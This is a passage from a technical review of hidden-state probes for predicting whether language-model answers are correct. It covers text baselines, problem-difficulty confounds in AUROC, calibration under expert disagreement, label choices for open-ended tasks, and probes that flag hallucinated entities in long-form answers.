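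The labels mattered as much as the baseline. With a simpler rule that graded answers by their keywords, the probes had an AUROC of 0.856 and seemed to transfer well, but the ten features reached 0.870. A keyword label depends partly on surface traits such as length. Longer answers tend to contain more of the keywords, so anything in the hidden states that reflects length will help predict the label. When the judges replaced the keyword rule, the share of answers labeled correct fell from 15.7% to 5.5%. Labeling essays by their overlap with a model essay would risk the same mistake.

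These results come from models with at most 8 billion parameters that fail in obvious ways. A stronger model writes complete, well-formed sentences whether it is right or wrong, so the ten features would be less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones. Villuri and colleagues claim only that an experiment of this design can't show that the hidden states encode correctness. They leave open the possibility that the states do encode it.

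With better reasoners, the probe narrowly outperforms a text baseline. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* tests probes on two Qwen3 models solving hard mathematics problems. The baseline uses eleven features of the reasoning trace, such as how often the model backtracks, where the final answer appears and how long the sentences are. It has an AUROC of 0.78 for the 4-billion-parameter model and 0.77 for the 8-billion-parameter model, while the probe has 0.81 for both. The difference is statistically clear but smaller than the 0.05 that the researchers had set in advance as the minimum evidence that a probe uses information in the hidden states.

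*Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) reports a much wider gap of 0.20 between predictions from hidden states and predictions from the surface of the text, across nine models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Its probe scores 0.95 on whole traces and 0.79 after the first reasoning step, before any error appears in the text. But the size of such a gap depends on how well the text reader performs, and some text readers are much better than others.

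*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* shows how much this can matter. It studies Ouro-RLTT, a 2.6-billion-parameter looped model, which runs the same layers four times for each token. The study generated about 600 synthetic logic questions, recorded the hidden states over the first 48 tokens of each answer, and kept only the answers that hadn't stated a conclusion by then. The table shows how well different methods predicted whether the final answer would be correct.

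| Method | What it uses | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Token confidence | probabilities of the first 48 tokens | 0.515 |
| Fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B | question and first 48 tokens | 0.552 |
| TF-IDF classifier | word frequencies in the same text | 0.641 |
| Difficulty features | proof depth and prompt length | 0.686 |
| Probe | hidden states | 0.758 |
| Fine-tuned DeBERTa-v3-large | question and first 48 tokens | 0.770 |

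The probe performs well compared with token confidence or word frequencies, but it has no advantage over DeBERTa, a small language model fine-tuned to read the same text. That tie depends on how the answers are labeled. When the author labeled each answer by the first conclusion it stated instead of the last, DeBERTa dropped to 0.523 while the probe stayed at 0.777. Still, without the DeBERTa comparison, the results would have seemed to show that the hidden states contain something the text doesn't.

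### Hard problems and failed attempts

The difficulty features in the table use nothing the model wrote, yet they reach 0.686. This is a general problem with AUROC, which compares right answers with wrong ones whether or not they belong to the same problem. Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, separates the two kinds of comparison:

$$\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{pooled}} = \lambda\,\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{within}} + (1-\lambda)\,\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{between}}$$

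Here $\lambda$ is the share of right-wrong pairs in which both attempts are at the same problem. A predictor that uses only the problem gives all attempts at it the same score, so its AUROC within problems is exactly 0.5. Its overall AUROC can be much higher. Suppose a test has 50 easy problems, each with nine right attempts and one wrong, and 50 hard problems, each with one right attempt and nine wrong. That makes 500 right and 500 wrong attempts, or 250,000 pairs, of which only 900 are within a problem. A predictor that scores every attempt at an easy problem 0.9 and every attempt at a hard one 0.1 has an overall AUROC of 0.90, even though it uses no information about individual attempts.

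Real data look much like this. Bulut took 192,315 solutions by DeepSeek R1 and, without reading them, predicted whether each was correct from the success rate of the other attempts at the same problem. Most problems had only one other attempt, but the AUROC was 0.873, which is within the range reported for probes. The same method reached 0.917 with a different model on the science questions in GPQA.

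Bulut then reconstructed a published experiment in which a probe predicted success from the first four tokens of a solution. The data were 128 MATH problems, with 256 attempts at each by a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model. Across all problems, the probe's AUROC was 0.849. Between attempts at the same problem, it was 0.496, which is chance, on the 22 problems with enough successes and failures. A probe trained specifically to compare attempts at the same problem reached at most 0.556. Most of this weak signal came from three problems, and in two of those the failed attempts were four to six times shorter than the successful ones.

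This doesn't refute Zhang and colleagues, whose probe uses the hidden state at an intermediate answer, when the model has done far more of the calculation. Bulut only predicts that their figures would shrink under the same test. Their data contain several answers to each problem, but in a test with hundreds of problems, pairs of answers to the same problem are too small a share of all pairs to affect the AUROC much. *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* (2026) gives independent evidence that hidden states contain information about difficulty. Its linear probes on reasoning models explained 22% to 37% of the variation in difficulty among programming-contest problems, well above what simple features of the prompt could explain.

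The looped-model study does more to rule out question difficulty as the explanation for the probe's performance. On a second set of 1,164 harder logic questions, a baseline using token confidence and six facts about the question had an AUROC of 0.681, and the hidden states alone had 0.683. Combining them gave 0.734, a borderline improvement that could be due to chance. The author then compared right and wrong answers to the same question, which keeps difficulty constant. The probe scored the right answer higher in 74% of 73 pairs, so it must have used something other than difficulty.

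The probe may have been detecting haste. In most pairs, the wrong answer stated its conclusion sooner than the right one. Over a larger set of 237 pairs, the probe chose correctly 76% of the time when the wrong answer reached its conclusion sooner and 52% of the time otherwise. The probe read only text from before the conclusion, so it seems to have detected that the model was about to state a conclusion too early. The word-frequency classifier detected this equally well, choosing correctly in 75% of the 73 pairs. The probe chose correctly in only 53% of pairs on grade-school mathematics and 57% on a closely related model, neither clearly different from chance.

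Haste might well be a bad sign in an essay too, but that would have to be shown.

### Taking the visible cues away

Villuri and colleagues also designed a test in which the model answers only YES or NO, so its writing can't contain signs that go along with correctness. The model receives a list of premises and a candidate conclusion and must say whether the conclusion follows. The test has 600 valid conclusions and 600 invalid ones, each made by changing one element of a valid conclusion. Most of the changes are simple negations, but some only swap words. For example, "the application builds successfully and CI marks the module as tested" becomes "the module builds successfully and CI marks the application as tested" (CI is an automatic testing system).

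Qwen3-0.6B answered YES all 1,200 times, so its accuracy was exactly 50%. A linear probe on its hidden states separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.964. The probe was always tested on a logical structure that its training data didn't contain. On its face, this shows that the model's hidden states contain information about validity that its answers don't reflect.

Most of that information was also in the model's output scores. Before choosing a token, a language model computes a score, called a logit, for every possible token. Ranking the conclusions by the difference between the YES and NO logits gave an AUROC of 0.887, without a probe or training. Suppose the difference is 6 and 5 for two valid conclusions and 4 and 3 for two invalid ones. The ranking is perfect, but the model outputs YES all four times because every difference is above zero. Raising the threshold to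 4.5 would make all four answers correct. When Villuri and colleagues fitted a single threshold on the other logical structures, accuracy rose from 50% to 81%. Showing the model four worked examples had nearly the same effect.

The probe's lead over the output scores was 0.076 for this model and only about 0.01 for the versions with 4 and 8 billion parameters. Even so, on the 82 trials that the 4-billion-parameter model got wrong, a hidden-state probe gave the right verdict 63% of the time.

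Checking the logic doesn't account for all of the 0.964, either. The researchers trained another probe on hidden states computed without the premises, so that the model saw only the candidate conclusion, and it reached 0.817. It reached 0.933 on negated sentences, which are often less plausible in themselves. On conclusions that used the same words in different roles, it reached only 0.592, while the probe with access to the premises reached 0.915. So the hidden states contain some information about whether the conclusion follows, mixed with a good deal about whether it sounds plausible. Readers of an essay or a piece of advice would want help catching plausible statements that don't follow.

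Villuri and colleagues built a maze task to remove plausibility altogether. An ant starts at the origin of a grid and makes a series of moves, such as 3 units left and 2 units up, and the candidate statement gives its final position, here (−3, 2). Every false position is the true endpoint of some other path of the same length. Positions in true and false statements therefore have the same distribution, and a probe given only the statement scores exactly 0.500.

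On paths of four to six moves, the 0.6-billion-parameter model's output scores had an AUROC of 0.538 and the probe had 0.581. The model couldn't follow these paths without writing out the steps, so there was almost no computed result for the probe to detect. On paths of two or three moves, which the model could partly follow, the output scores had an AUROC of 0.587 and the probe had 0.704. This is probably the cleanest evidence that a probe can detect a computed result and not just a cue in the text. However, the signal is much weaker than the 0.964 on the logic task, and it depends on the model having done the computation.

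### How much hidden states add to the output

A probe's AUROC doesn't show what the probe would add for someone who already has the model's output. Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, measured this with two cybersecurity tasks. In the first, the model reads a description of a software weakness or an attack technique and writes its catalog identifier in free text. An answer counts as wrong if it contains an identifier that doesn't exist. The second uses multiple-choice questions. The baseline combines the answer itself, its format, its text, the prompt, and confidence signals that include token probabilities and agreement between repeated answers.

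| Model | Task | Output baseline | Hidden states alone | Both | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | identifier recall | 0.989 | 0.944 | 0.991 | 0.002 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | identifier recall | 0.971 | 0.915 | 0.975 | 0.004 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | multiple choice | 0.820 | 0.829 | 0.849 | 0.029 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | multiple choice | 0.747 | 0.792 | 0.806 | 0.060 |

Hidden states appear to perform best on identifier recall, but there they add almost nothing to what the identifier alone can predict. For Qwen, a classifier that uses only the identifier's characters predicts errors with an AUROC of 0.98. The label depends only on whether the identifier exists, and the same identifiers could appear in both the training and test data, so a classifier could simply memorize which ones were invented. Although the output is free text, the task isn't open-ended in the way that writing an essay is.

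On multiple choice, the hidden states improve on the text baseline. Llama tends to explain its choice, and when Li and colleagues included the whole explanation in the baseline, the gain from hidden states shrank from 0.060 to 0.039 but remained clearly above zero. A better text model than their word-frequency model might reduce the gain further, but the result counts against the view that probes only detect what the text already shows.

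### Which errors the probe misses

An AUROC of 0.81 also conceals large differences between kinds of error. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* sorts wrong traces by whether the model could still have reached the right answer. If $s_t$ is the problem together with the first $t$ steps of the trace, the continuation value $V_t$ is the probability that the model reaches a correct answer from there:

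$$V_t = \Pr(Y = 1 \mid s_t) \approx \frac{Y_1 + Y_2 + \dots + Y_K}{K}$$

$Y$ is 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. To estimate $V_t$, the researchers let the model finish the trace $K$ times (usually eight) from the same point, recorded the outcomes $Y_1$ to $Y_K$, and took the share of correct answers, called the rollout rate. If six of eight continuations succeed, the estimate is 0.75. They considered a trace unrecoverable from the first point at which this rate was at most 0.1 and remained so for the rest of the trace.

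This gives three kinds of failure. The rates in the table are invented, but the last column shows how often the 8-billion-parameter model's probe missed each kind by giving a wrong trace a final score of at least 0.5.

| Failure | Example of rollout rates along the trace | Missed by the probe |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gap: no real chance from the start | 0, 0, 0, 0 | within two points of 81% |
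| PIT: one step makes the trace unrecoverable | 0.75, 0.75, 0, 0 | 81% |
| Near miss: recoverable throughout | 0.75, 0.5, 0.5, 0.25 | 47% |

The probe therefore does worst where another attempt from the same point wouldn't help. It may be responding to how settled the model's answer is. In a near miss, the model might still reach either a right or a wrong answer, and the hidden states may reflect that. After a sign error that goes uncorrected, the model can proceed to a wrong answer as smoothly as to a right one. The study doesn't test this explanation. A second probe, trained partly on rollout rates, ranked these two kinds of failure in the opposite order using the same hidden states, so those states do contain some information about the missed errors. The two probes differed in several other ways, so the training labels may not fully explain the different rankings.

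Finding the fatal step was harder. For the 4-billion model, a probe trained to find it failed in all ten runs to beat a rule that picks a point at a fixed fraction of the trace's length. Fatal steps tend to come late, about 70% of the way through, so a fixed point is a decent guess. The labels also come from only a few continuations at each point, so they are mostly noise and the probe can't learn much from them.

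Rollout rates give more detailed labels than a single verdict on the final answer, which makes them attractive for long arguments, but they also need an answer checker. A model could write eight endings to an essay from any paragraph, but without a checker there would be no $Y$ to count. Even in mathematics, a continuation that reaches the right answer through an invalid argument counts as a success.

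### When the argument is the product

Coherence is another sign that usually accompanies correctness. In *PAIR*, Kim, In and colleagues (2026) tested cases where the coherent next step was wrong, using tasks in which a model takes several steps with software tools. They trained linear probes on sequences whose earlier steps were correct. Then they planted an error in the earlier steps and had the probes score two possible next steps, one that smoothly continued the error and one that corrected it. All three kinds of hidden-state probe performed at or below chance, because they tended to give the step that continued the error a higher score.

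The test is deliberately adversarial, and the probes had never seen planted errors in training. In the training data, a step that fitted the earlier steps was usually correct, so the labels did not determine which of the two properties the probe would learn. The test is relevant to essays because a probe trained on mathematics would have a similar problem there. It might give a high score to an essay built consistently on a false premise and a low score to a paragraph that admitted the mistake. Probes on the model's attention, which reflect where the model takes information from instead of what it has computed, did much better on the planted errors but worse on ordinary sequences.

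A correct final answer can mislead in the same way. Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, compiled mathematics solutions with the right answer but bad reasoning. In some, they removed a necessary step or shuffled the steps. In others, they left out a premise from the problem or had a language model write a circular argument. They asked reasoning models to grade the solutions. Every model could solve at least 94% of the problems, but GPT-5 recognized only 52% of the solutions as flawed, and the best model, Claude Fable 5, recognized 83%. On an easier selection, people with no special training solved 81% of the problems and recognized 75% of the flawed solutions.

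In one example, Jeff has 60 vehicles and twice as many cars as trucks. The solution uses a nonexistent "Principle of Quantifiable Equilibrium" to conclude that there must be 20 trucks. GPT-6 Astra gave the solution full marks and credited it with an equation that isn't in it.

Sun and colleagues tested whether the flaws could at least be detected from the model's hidden states. They trained linear probes on the hidden state at the end of each solution, before the model began its assessment. For GPT-oss-20B, an open model from OpenAI, a probe was 89% accurate on solutions the model later graded correctly, but worse than chance on flawed solutions the model later accepted.

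The second result is not very surprising, because the model's verdict always matched the truth in the probe's training data. A probe that only predicted the verdict would do very well on that data and fail on every solution that fooled the model. The stronger evidence is that accuracy on the fooled cases stayed near chance even after they were added to the training data. A weighted sum of the hidden state couldn't separate these bad arguments from good ones, though a more complex probe might.

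Sun and colleagues then tested whether the model accepted flawed solutions because their answers were correct. They copied solutions it had accepted and added one to the answer in each copy. They recorded the hidden states at the changed answer and substituted them for the original states while the model read the unchanged solution. This reversed the verdict in 56% of cases for GPT-oss-20B and in 52% to 86% for three Qwen3 models. The flawed reasoning was the same before and after, so in these cases acceptance had depended on the answer.

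None of this is a serious problem for someone who only wants to know how many trucks Jeff has, but a lawyer who has to defend a position in court needs the argument itself to hold. If a memo correctly predicts that a tenant will win but relies on a rule that doesn't apply, a probe trained on case outcomes would learn to treat the memo as a success. A probe trained on outcomes would also learn to treat advice as a success when it only happens to turn out well.

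Sun and colleagues tested only mathematics, so their results leave open how the bias appears where an argument's validity is less clear-cut. The bias might be weaker in essays, because many have no short answer that a model could work out for itself and look for in the text. It might also become a preference for whatever thesis the model already favors. In their tests, the probes did worst on arguments the model had wrongly accepted, which are the ones where a reader would most need a second opinion.

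## What is there to predict when no single answer is correct?

The probes described so far learned from labels that few people would dispute, because someone could check each answer against a known one. To train a probe on essays or advice, researchers first have to decide what the labels should record.

### Four kinds of task

Open-ended tasks differ in how much of the answer someone can check. One dispute between a tenant and a landlord can raise four kinds of question.

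| Kind of task | Example | What someone can check |
|---|---|---|
| One checkable answer | The landlord returned €1,150 of a €1,800 deposit. How much did he keep? | The figure, €650 |
| A reference answer with free wording | Why did the court side with the tenant? | Whether the answer gives the court's reason |
| Many acceptable answers made of checkable claims | What are the tenant's rights if the landlord sells the building? | Each statement about the law |
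| Quality on which informed people disagree | Should the tenant sue or settle? | The facts behind the advice, but not the advice itself |

Free wording is a fairly small obstacle if a reference answer exists, because a language model can compare the response with the reference, as one did for Khanmohammadi and colleagues.

The question about the tenant's rights is harder because two good answers might not share a single sentence, so comparing them with one reference wouldn't judge either one fairly. Checking each claim separately isn't enough either, because an accurate overview might leave out the one right this tenant needs to know about.

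Two experienced lawyers can agree about the facts and the law and still give opposite advice on whether to sue, because one worries more about the cost of losing. Looking things up won't settle that disagreement. Fiction is similar. *Reverse-Engineered Reasoning for Open-Ended Generation* (Wang, Que and colleagues, 2025) notes that creative writing has no single objective ground truth and that readers judge it by qualities such as originality and emotional resonance. Many real requests mix parts that can be checked with parts that depend on judgment. A legal memo contains dates, precedents, an explanation and a recommendation, and a single label for the whole memo has to combine assessments of all of them.

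Proofs and plans can be written in many ways, but each step is still right or wrong. A correct ending doesn't guarantee correct steps, because when the task is to prove a given theorem, even an invalid attempt can end with the theorem. In *Reasoning with Confidence*, Ni, Fadeeva and colleagues (2025) therefore had DeepSeek R1 label each step separately, with access to the reference answer. Its labels matched human labels on 87% of the proof steps they checked and on 91% to 96% of the steps in three planning tasks. Labels of this quality are good enough to train on, but the researchers deliberately chose tasks whose steps can be verified unambiguously, which is true of few steps in, say, an argument for settling out of court.

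### The label fixes the meaning of the score

Let $h$ be the hidden state that the probe reads and $Y$ the label, and let $q = \Pr(Y=1 \mid h)$ be the probability that an answer with this hidden state has the label 1. If the probe outputs $p$, its average loss is

$$L(p) = -q\log p - (1-q)\log(1-p)$$

This is the cross-entropy loss that Zhang and colleagues used, without their weights. Its slope is

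$$\frac{dL}{dp} = -\frac{q}{p} + \frac{1-q}{1-p}$$

which is zero only when $p = q$. For example, if $q$ is 0.6, the average loss is 0.67 for an output of 0.6, 0.69 for an output of 0.5 and 0.98 for an output of 0.9. The best possible output is the probability of the label given the hidden state, whatever the label happens to record.

Weighting the loss changes the best output. If the positive-label term has weight $k$, the best output becomes $kq/(kq + 1 - q)$. The combined weight of about 1.2 that Zhang and colleagues selected for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model on GSM8K raises 0.6 only slightly, to 0.64. Their class-balancing factor of 0.41 alone would have lowered 0.6 to 0.38.

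The same loss works with labels between 0 and 1, such as the share of points an answer earns on a rubric (a list of grading criteria). The best output is then the average label. An output of 0.7 would mean that answers like this one earn 70% of the points on average, which is different from a 70% chance of being good.

### When experts disagree

Suppose ten experts read an answer and six accept it. We could label the answer with the verdict of one expert picked at random, which is 1 (accept) six times in ten, or with the majority verdict, which is always 1. A probe trained on many answers like this should output 0.6 with the first kind of label and 1 with the second, assuming the hidden states distinguish these answers from others.

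Each probe is perfectly calibrated to its own labels but looks badly calibrated on the other's. Among 100 such answers, about 60 of the random verdicts are positive, so the probe that outputs 1 is off by 0.4 on those labels. All 100 majority verdicts are positive, so the probe that outputs 0.6 is also off by 0.4 on those. A tenant who sees a score of 1 will probably not guess that four in ten experts would reject the advice.

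In *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*, Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022) demonstrated the problem using ChaosNLI, a dataset in which 100 people judged whether the first sentence in each pair implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. An ideal classifier, whose outputs were exactly the proportions of these votes, had an ECE of 0.25 against majority labels. This was worse than the 0.14 of RoBERTa, a small language model trained for the task. The ideal classifier's top choice always matched the majority, so it was 100% accurate, but its average confidence was only about 75%. The effect would be smaller on ordinary data, because ChaosNLI consists of pairs on which earlier annotators had been split.

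Baan and colleagues propose measuring how far the classifier's probabilities are from the human proportions on each item:

$$\mathrm{DistCE}(x) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{c}\lvert f_c(x) - \pi_c(x)\rvert$$

Here $f_c(x)$ is the classifier's probability for option $c$ and $\pi_c(x)$ is the share of people who chose it. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) gives the example of a vote split 62%, 25% and 13%, where standard ECE would treat a confidence of 0.62 as too low. By the new measure, outputs of 0.62, 0.25 and 0.13 have an error of zero, and outputs of 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05 have an error of 0.18. The two measures can differ sharply. Temperature scaling, a standard correction that divides a classifier's raw scores by a constant, lowered RoBERTa's ECE from 0.14 to 0.03 but lowered its average distance from the human votes only from 0.26 to 0.22.

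Later work has mostly accepted the criticism and asked which part of the procedure causes the problem. Leznik (2026), in *Soft Mean Expected Calibration Error (SMECE)*, argues that ECE is the wrong measure whenever the labels are themselves probabilities, but his analysis supports a narrower conclusion. If a model outputs the true probabilities, its ECE against randomly drawn verdicts tends to zero as the data grow. It stays above zero, at 0.115 in his simulation, only when a cutoff has turned each probability into a yes or a no. A majority vote applies such a cutoff but a random draw does not, so ordinary ECE remains usable with random verdicts.

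Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, found that random verdicts also work well as labels, at least for correcting an existing classifier. They used temperature scaling on ChaosNLI and measured ECE against randomly drawn human verdicts. For a larger version of RoBERTa, ECE was 27.8% before correction, 10.6% after correction with majority labels, 3.2% with the full set of votes, and 2.8% with a single random vote per item. This suggests that 1,000 answers may not need 10,000 expert verdicts. But temperature scaling adjusts only one number, and a probe with thousands of weights may need many more examples to average out the randomness in single verdicts.

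The choice of label doesn't always matter this much. In *Calibrate, Don't Retrain* (2026), a study of cyberbullying severity, a correction fitted to majority labels reduced one measure of distance to the annotators' votes from 0.294 to 0.164. A correction fitted to the votes themselves reduced it to 0.144, so most of the improvement didn't depend on knowing how the annotators had split. All these studies use classifiers that choose among a few fixed options, which is much simpler than judging an essay.

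Even a well-calibrated probe trained on random verdicts has an ambiguous output. A score of 0.5 could mean that experts are evenly split on every answer of this type. It could also mean that half of these answers are excellent and half are terrible, and the probe can't distinguish them. A second opinion would help only in the second case. *Interpreting Predictive Probabilities* (Baan, Fernández and colleagues, 2024) discusses the same ambiguity in classifiers and recommends using the predicted probabilities to represent human disagreement and estimating the model's own errors separately. A probe could similarly have two outputs, but training the disagreement output would require several verdicts on at least some answers.

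Disagreement among experts also limits the AUROC a probe can reach. Suppose 60% of experts accept each answer in one half of a test set and 40% accept each answer in the other half. A probe that outputs these shares has an AUROC of 1 if each answer is labelled with the majority verdict, but only 0.60 if each is labelled with the verdict of one randomly chosen expert, and no probe could do better. An AUROC of 0.60 might therefore be the best possible result here, though it would be a poor one in mathematics.

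The labels also depend on who the experts are. Tenants' lawyers and landlords' lawyers might accept different answers, and an average over both groups may not reflect the views of either. A company could instead write detailed guidelines and train its graders to apply them consistently. That would remove much of the disagreement, but the score would then be the probability that an answer satisfies the guidelines.

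### Where to read the hidden state

Even with a settled label, early exit has another problem, because an unfinished essay contains no intermediate answer for the probe to score and the model to return.

In an example from Wang and colleagues, a model plans a story about a hero sent to another world in its reasoning trace. After "Hmm... Alternatively", it turns to the hero's emotional journey, and after "Wait", it adds a subplot to make the plot less straightforward. Zhang and colleagues' keyword search would divide this trace at "Wait" and "Alternatively", but none of the pieces would contain a story. The words also may not mark natural stopping points, because Wang and colleagues prompted the model that wrote their training data to include such phrases.

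The trace can still be stopped early. *Early Stopping in Large Reasoning Models* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual procedure, which is to cut the trace at some point, insert a marker that ends the reasoning, and let the model write its answer from what it has so far. If the answer is an essay, it doesn't exist yet when the probe gives its score, so the score would have to be a forecast of the essay's quality, averaged over the different essays the model might write from the same partial trace.

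Labels for such forecasts take a lot of work to produce. With 1,000 prompts, five stopping points per trace and four essays from each point, someone would have to judge 20,000 essays. Labeling took far less work in mathematics, where answers could be checked against a key.

Another approach is to have the model write a trial answer at each possible stopping point and stop when the answers no longer change. Nguyen and colleagues note that a trial answer can run to thousands of tokens and that free text and code can't be compared directly. In their tests on programming problems, where answers averaged about 600 tokens, they left out the methods that need complete trial answers.

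Xiang, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *When Is Thinking Enough?*, try to avoid intermediate answers, partly because these are hard to extract from open-ended writing. Whenever a word like "Wait" appears, the model rates from 0 to 100 whether its reasoning so far is sufficient to answer the question. On mathematics and science problems, the method shortened the reasoning by 29% to 35% with almost no loss of accuracy. But they tested it only on mathematics, science and programming, where "sufficient" can mean sufficient for a correct answer. For an essay, someone would still have to define what the reasoning should be sufficient for.

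Stopping early may also do more harm in an essay. Nguyen and colleagues found that some models kept reasoning inside the answer after a forced stop, and that some correct answers came with weaker reasoning. Someone who wants only a number can ignore both problems, but a person reading an essay would see them.

A probe can still read the hidden state at the end of a finished essay. This is enough to choose among several essays or to withhold them all, although a single hidden state must then carry information about several thousand words.

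### Five possible targets

A replacement for correctness has to suit the decision it will inform. The table compares five candidates, assuming a probe could estimate each perfectly. To inform a decision about when to stop, the probe has to forecast the first four for the answer the model would write if it stopped now.

| Target | Stopping | Choosing between answers | Declining to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
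| Probability that a judge accepts the answer | Yes | Partly, since good answers all score high | Yes |
| Expected rubric score | Yes, once the forecast stops rising | Yes | Yes, with a minimum score, but a high total can hide a serious fault |
| Probability of being preferred | Poorly, since it needs a later draft for comparison | Yes | No, since the best of several bad answers still wins |
| Share of claims supported | Poorly, since the answer may need more or different claims | Partly, but it favors short, cautious answers | Yes, but only for factual reliability |
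| Probability that further reasoning would not change the output | Yes | No | No, since the model may have settled on a bad answer |

Acceptance and preference are easy to confuse. Suppose four pieces of medical advice all recommend a dangerous dose, and the best written one wins 90% of its comparisons with the others. A preference probe should score it 0.9, while an acceptance probe should score it near zero. If two answers are both excellent, judges might accept each one 95% of the time but prefer one of them in 80% of comparisons. In that case, only the preference probe would help someone choose between them.

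Scoring by the share of supported claims favors answers that make few claims. An answer with three claims, all supported, scores 1, while one with 18 supported claims out of 20 scores 0.9, even though the longer answer may well be more useful.

The last target is attractive because nobody has to judge quality. A researcher would produce the labels by comparing the answer the model gives if stopped now with the one it gives after further reasoning. Researchers have already used this idea where answers are short. *When Does Learning to Stop Help?* lists a method that stops when consecutive answers agree, or that learns when to stop from the model's activations. But two essays written from the same notes will differ anyway, so someone has to decide which differences count. A new recommendation surely counts and a new opening sentence doesn't, but many differences are harder to classify. The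 same difficulty affects any label based on the model's agreement with itself.

Changing an answer doesn't always improve it. Nguyen and colleagues stopped traces at random points and sampled eight answers at each. In some cases, later answers were correct less often than earlier ones, by more than their model of random sampling variation predicted. A probe could therefore correctly predict that more reasoning would change the answer even when continuing would be a mistake.

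### Predicting clear failures

Defenders of correctness probes can reasonably reply that open-ended tasks still have clear failures. A legal memo may rest on a case that doesn't exist, or an essay may answer a different question from the one asked. Nearly every expert would reject such answers, so it hardly matters whether a probe is trained to predict a randomly chosen expert's verdict or the majority's. If 98% of experts would reject an answer, the first probe should output 0.02 and the second should output 0.

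The label could be 1, for a clear failure, if at least nine of ten experts reject the answer, and 0 otherwise. The probability of a clear failure is then well defined, and the cross-entropy argument applies to it unchanged. Borderline cases remain, but there are fewer of them. A panel of ten will almost always label an answer a clear failure if 99% of all experts would reject it, but only 38% of the time if 80% would.

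Identifying clear failures gives a probe most of what it needs for declining to answer, at least where the main aim is to avoid disasters. It helps much less with choosing between answers. If one answer in ten is a clear failure and failures occur independently, there is an 18% chance that exactly one of two answers to the same question is a clear failure. In the other 82% of cases, this gives no basis for choosing between them. Failures probably cluster on hard questions, which would make pairs that differ even rarer.

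The target is too lenient for deciding when to stop. A model may have enough notes to avoid a clearly failed essay long before it has enough to write a good one, so stopping as soon as failure is unlikely would often produce mediocre answers. The probe could still be useful for preventing the model from stopping while the risk of failure is high.

Some clear failures are also easy to find without a probe, like the half-finished conclusions in the study by Villuri and colleagues. A probe would be more valuable for failures that read well, such as a memo built on an invented precedent. These failures are harder to label, because an expert who doesn't look up the precedent may accept the memo.

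## Can a long answer be split into claims that are checked one by one?

Researchers can label a long answer by checking its claims one at a time. This helps with errors such as an invented precedent in a legal memo, which is hard to spot by reading but easy to look up. A language model extracts the checkable claims, and a model with web search grades each one as supported or not. Researchers then record the hidden states over the words of each claim and train a probe to predict the grade from them. On a new answer, the probe scores every claim without a web search.

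A grader checks each claim against the web instead of an answer key, so one long answer can give dozens of labels. The probe's score for each claim estimates how likely the grader is to call it unsupported.

### Labeling names, dates and citations

Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, used this method to find hallucinations, plausible statements that are false or made up. They labeled entities, such as names, dates and citations, because an entity occupies definite tokens and the probe can score it as soon as the model writes it. A claim may run over a whole sentence, and the usual fact-checking methods reword it before checking it, which breaks the link to the original tokens. *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (2025) also labels entities for this reason, and reports better detection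 with nonlinear probes.

The answers came from about 25,000 prompts on specialized topics, famous people, research literature and landmark American court cases. Each prompt asked for as many specific details as possible, which makes models more likely to invent some. Claude 4 Sonnet, a model from Anthropic, extracted the entities, searched the web and marked each one "supported", "not supported" or "insufficient information". The researchers counted entities with either of the last two labels as hallucinated. An entity also had to be right in its context, so a real judge named in the wrong case would count as an error.

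These labels are much noisier than an answer key. A person who checked 50 of them agreed with Claude on 84%. In a second check, the researchers planted 904 errors in reworded Wikipedia passages. Claude caught 81% of the errors but also flagged 16% of the unchanged entities it extracted. At those rates, if 25 of 100 entities were false, Claude would flag about 20 of the false ones and 12 of the 75 true ones. More than a third of the flagged entities would be true. A probe trained on such labels would partly learn which true statements are hard to confirm online.

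The basic probe is a weighted sum of the hidden state at a layer about 95% of the way through the model. It scores every token, and an entity's score is the highest score among its tokens. In "born in 2002", for example, only the last digits may be wrong. The training loss reflects this:

$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\omega)\sum_i w_i\,\mathrm{BCE}(y_i,p_i) + \omega\sum_s \mathrm{BCE}\big(y_s,\max_{i\in s}p_i\big)$$

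BCE is the binary cross-entropy loss, $p_i$ is the score of token $i$, and $y_i$ and $y_s$ are the labels of the token and of the entity $s$. The weight $w_i$ is 10 inside entities and 1 elsewhere. Suppose the four tokens of a false date score 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9. The first sum penalizes the three low scores, while the second uses only the 0.9 and adds a loss of about 0.1. During training $\omega$ rises from 0 to 1, so the probe first learns from every token and later mainly from the highest-scoring token in each entity.

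Obeso and colleagues also trained LoRA probes, which add a small set of adjustable weights inside the language model. These perform better, but they alter the model, so they aren't probes in the strict sense.

### How well the probes find invented details

The table compares both kinds of probe with semantic entropy, which measures how much repeated answers to the same prompt differ in meaning. LongFact contains requests for long factual answers. HealthBench contains medical questions, which the researchers kept out of the training data. All figures are AUROC.

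| Test | Model | Semantic entropy | Linear probe | LoRA probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact | Llama 8B | 0.719 | 0.854 | 0.894 |
| LongFact | Llama 70B | 0.714 | 0.867 | 0.905 |
| HealthBench | Llama 8B | 0.654 | 0.856 | 0.896 |
| HealthBench | Llama 70B | 0.604 | 0.873 | 0.906 |
| TriviaQA (short answers) | Llama 8B | 0.910 | 0.918 | 0.965 |
| TriviaQA (short answers) | Llama 70B | 0.810 | 0.948 | 0.983 |
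| MATH | Llama 8B | 0.852 | 0.845 | 0.885 |
| MATH | Llama 70B | 0.793 | 0.864 | 0.875 |

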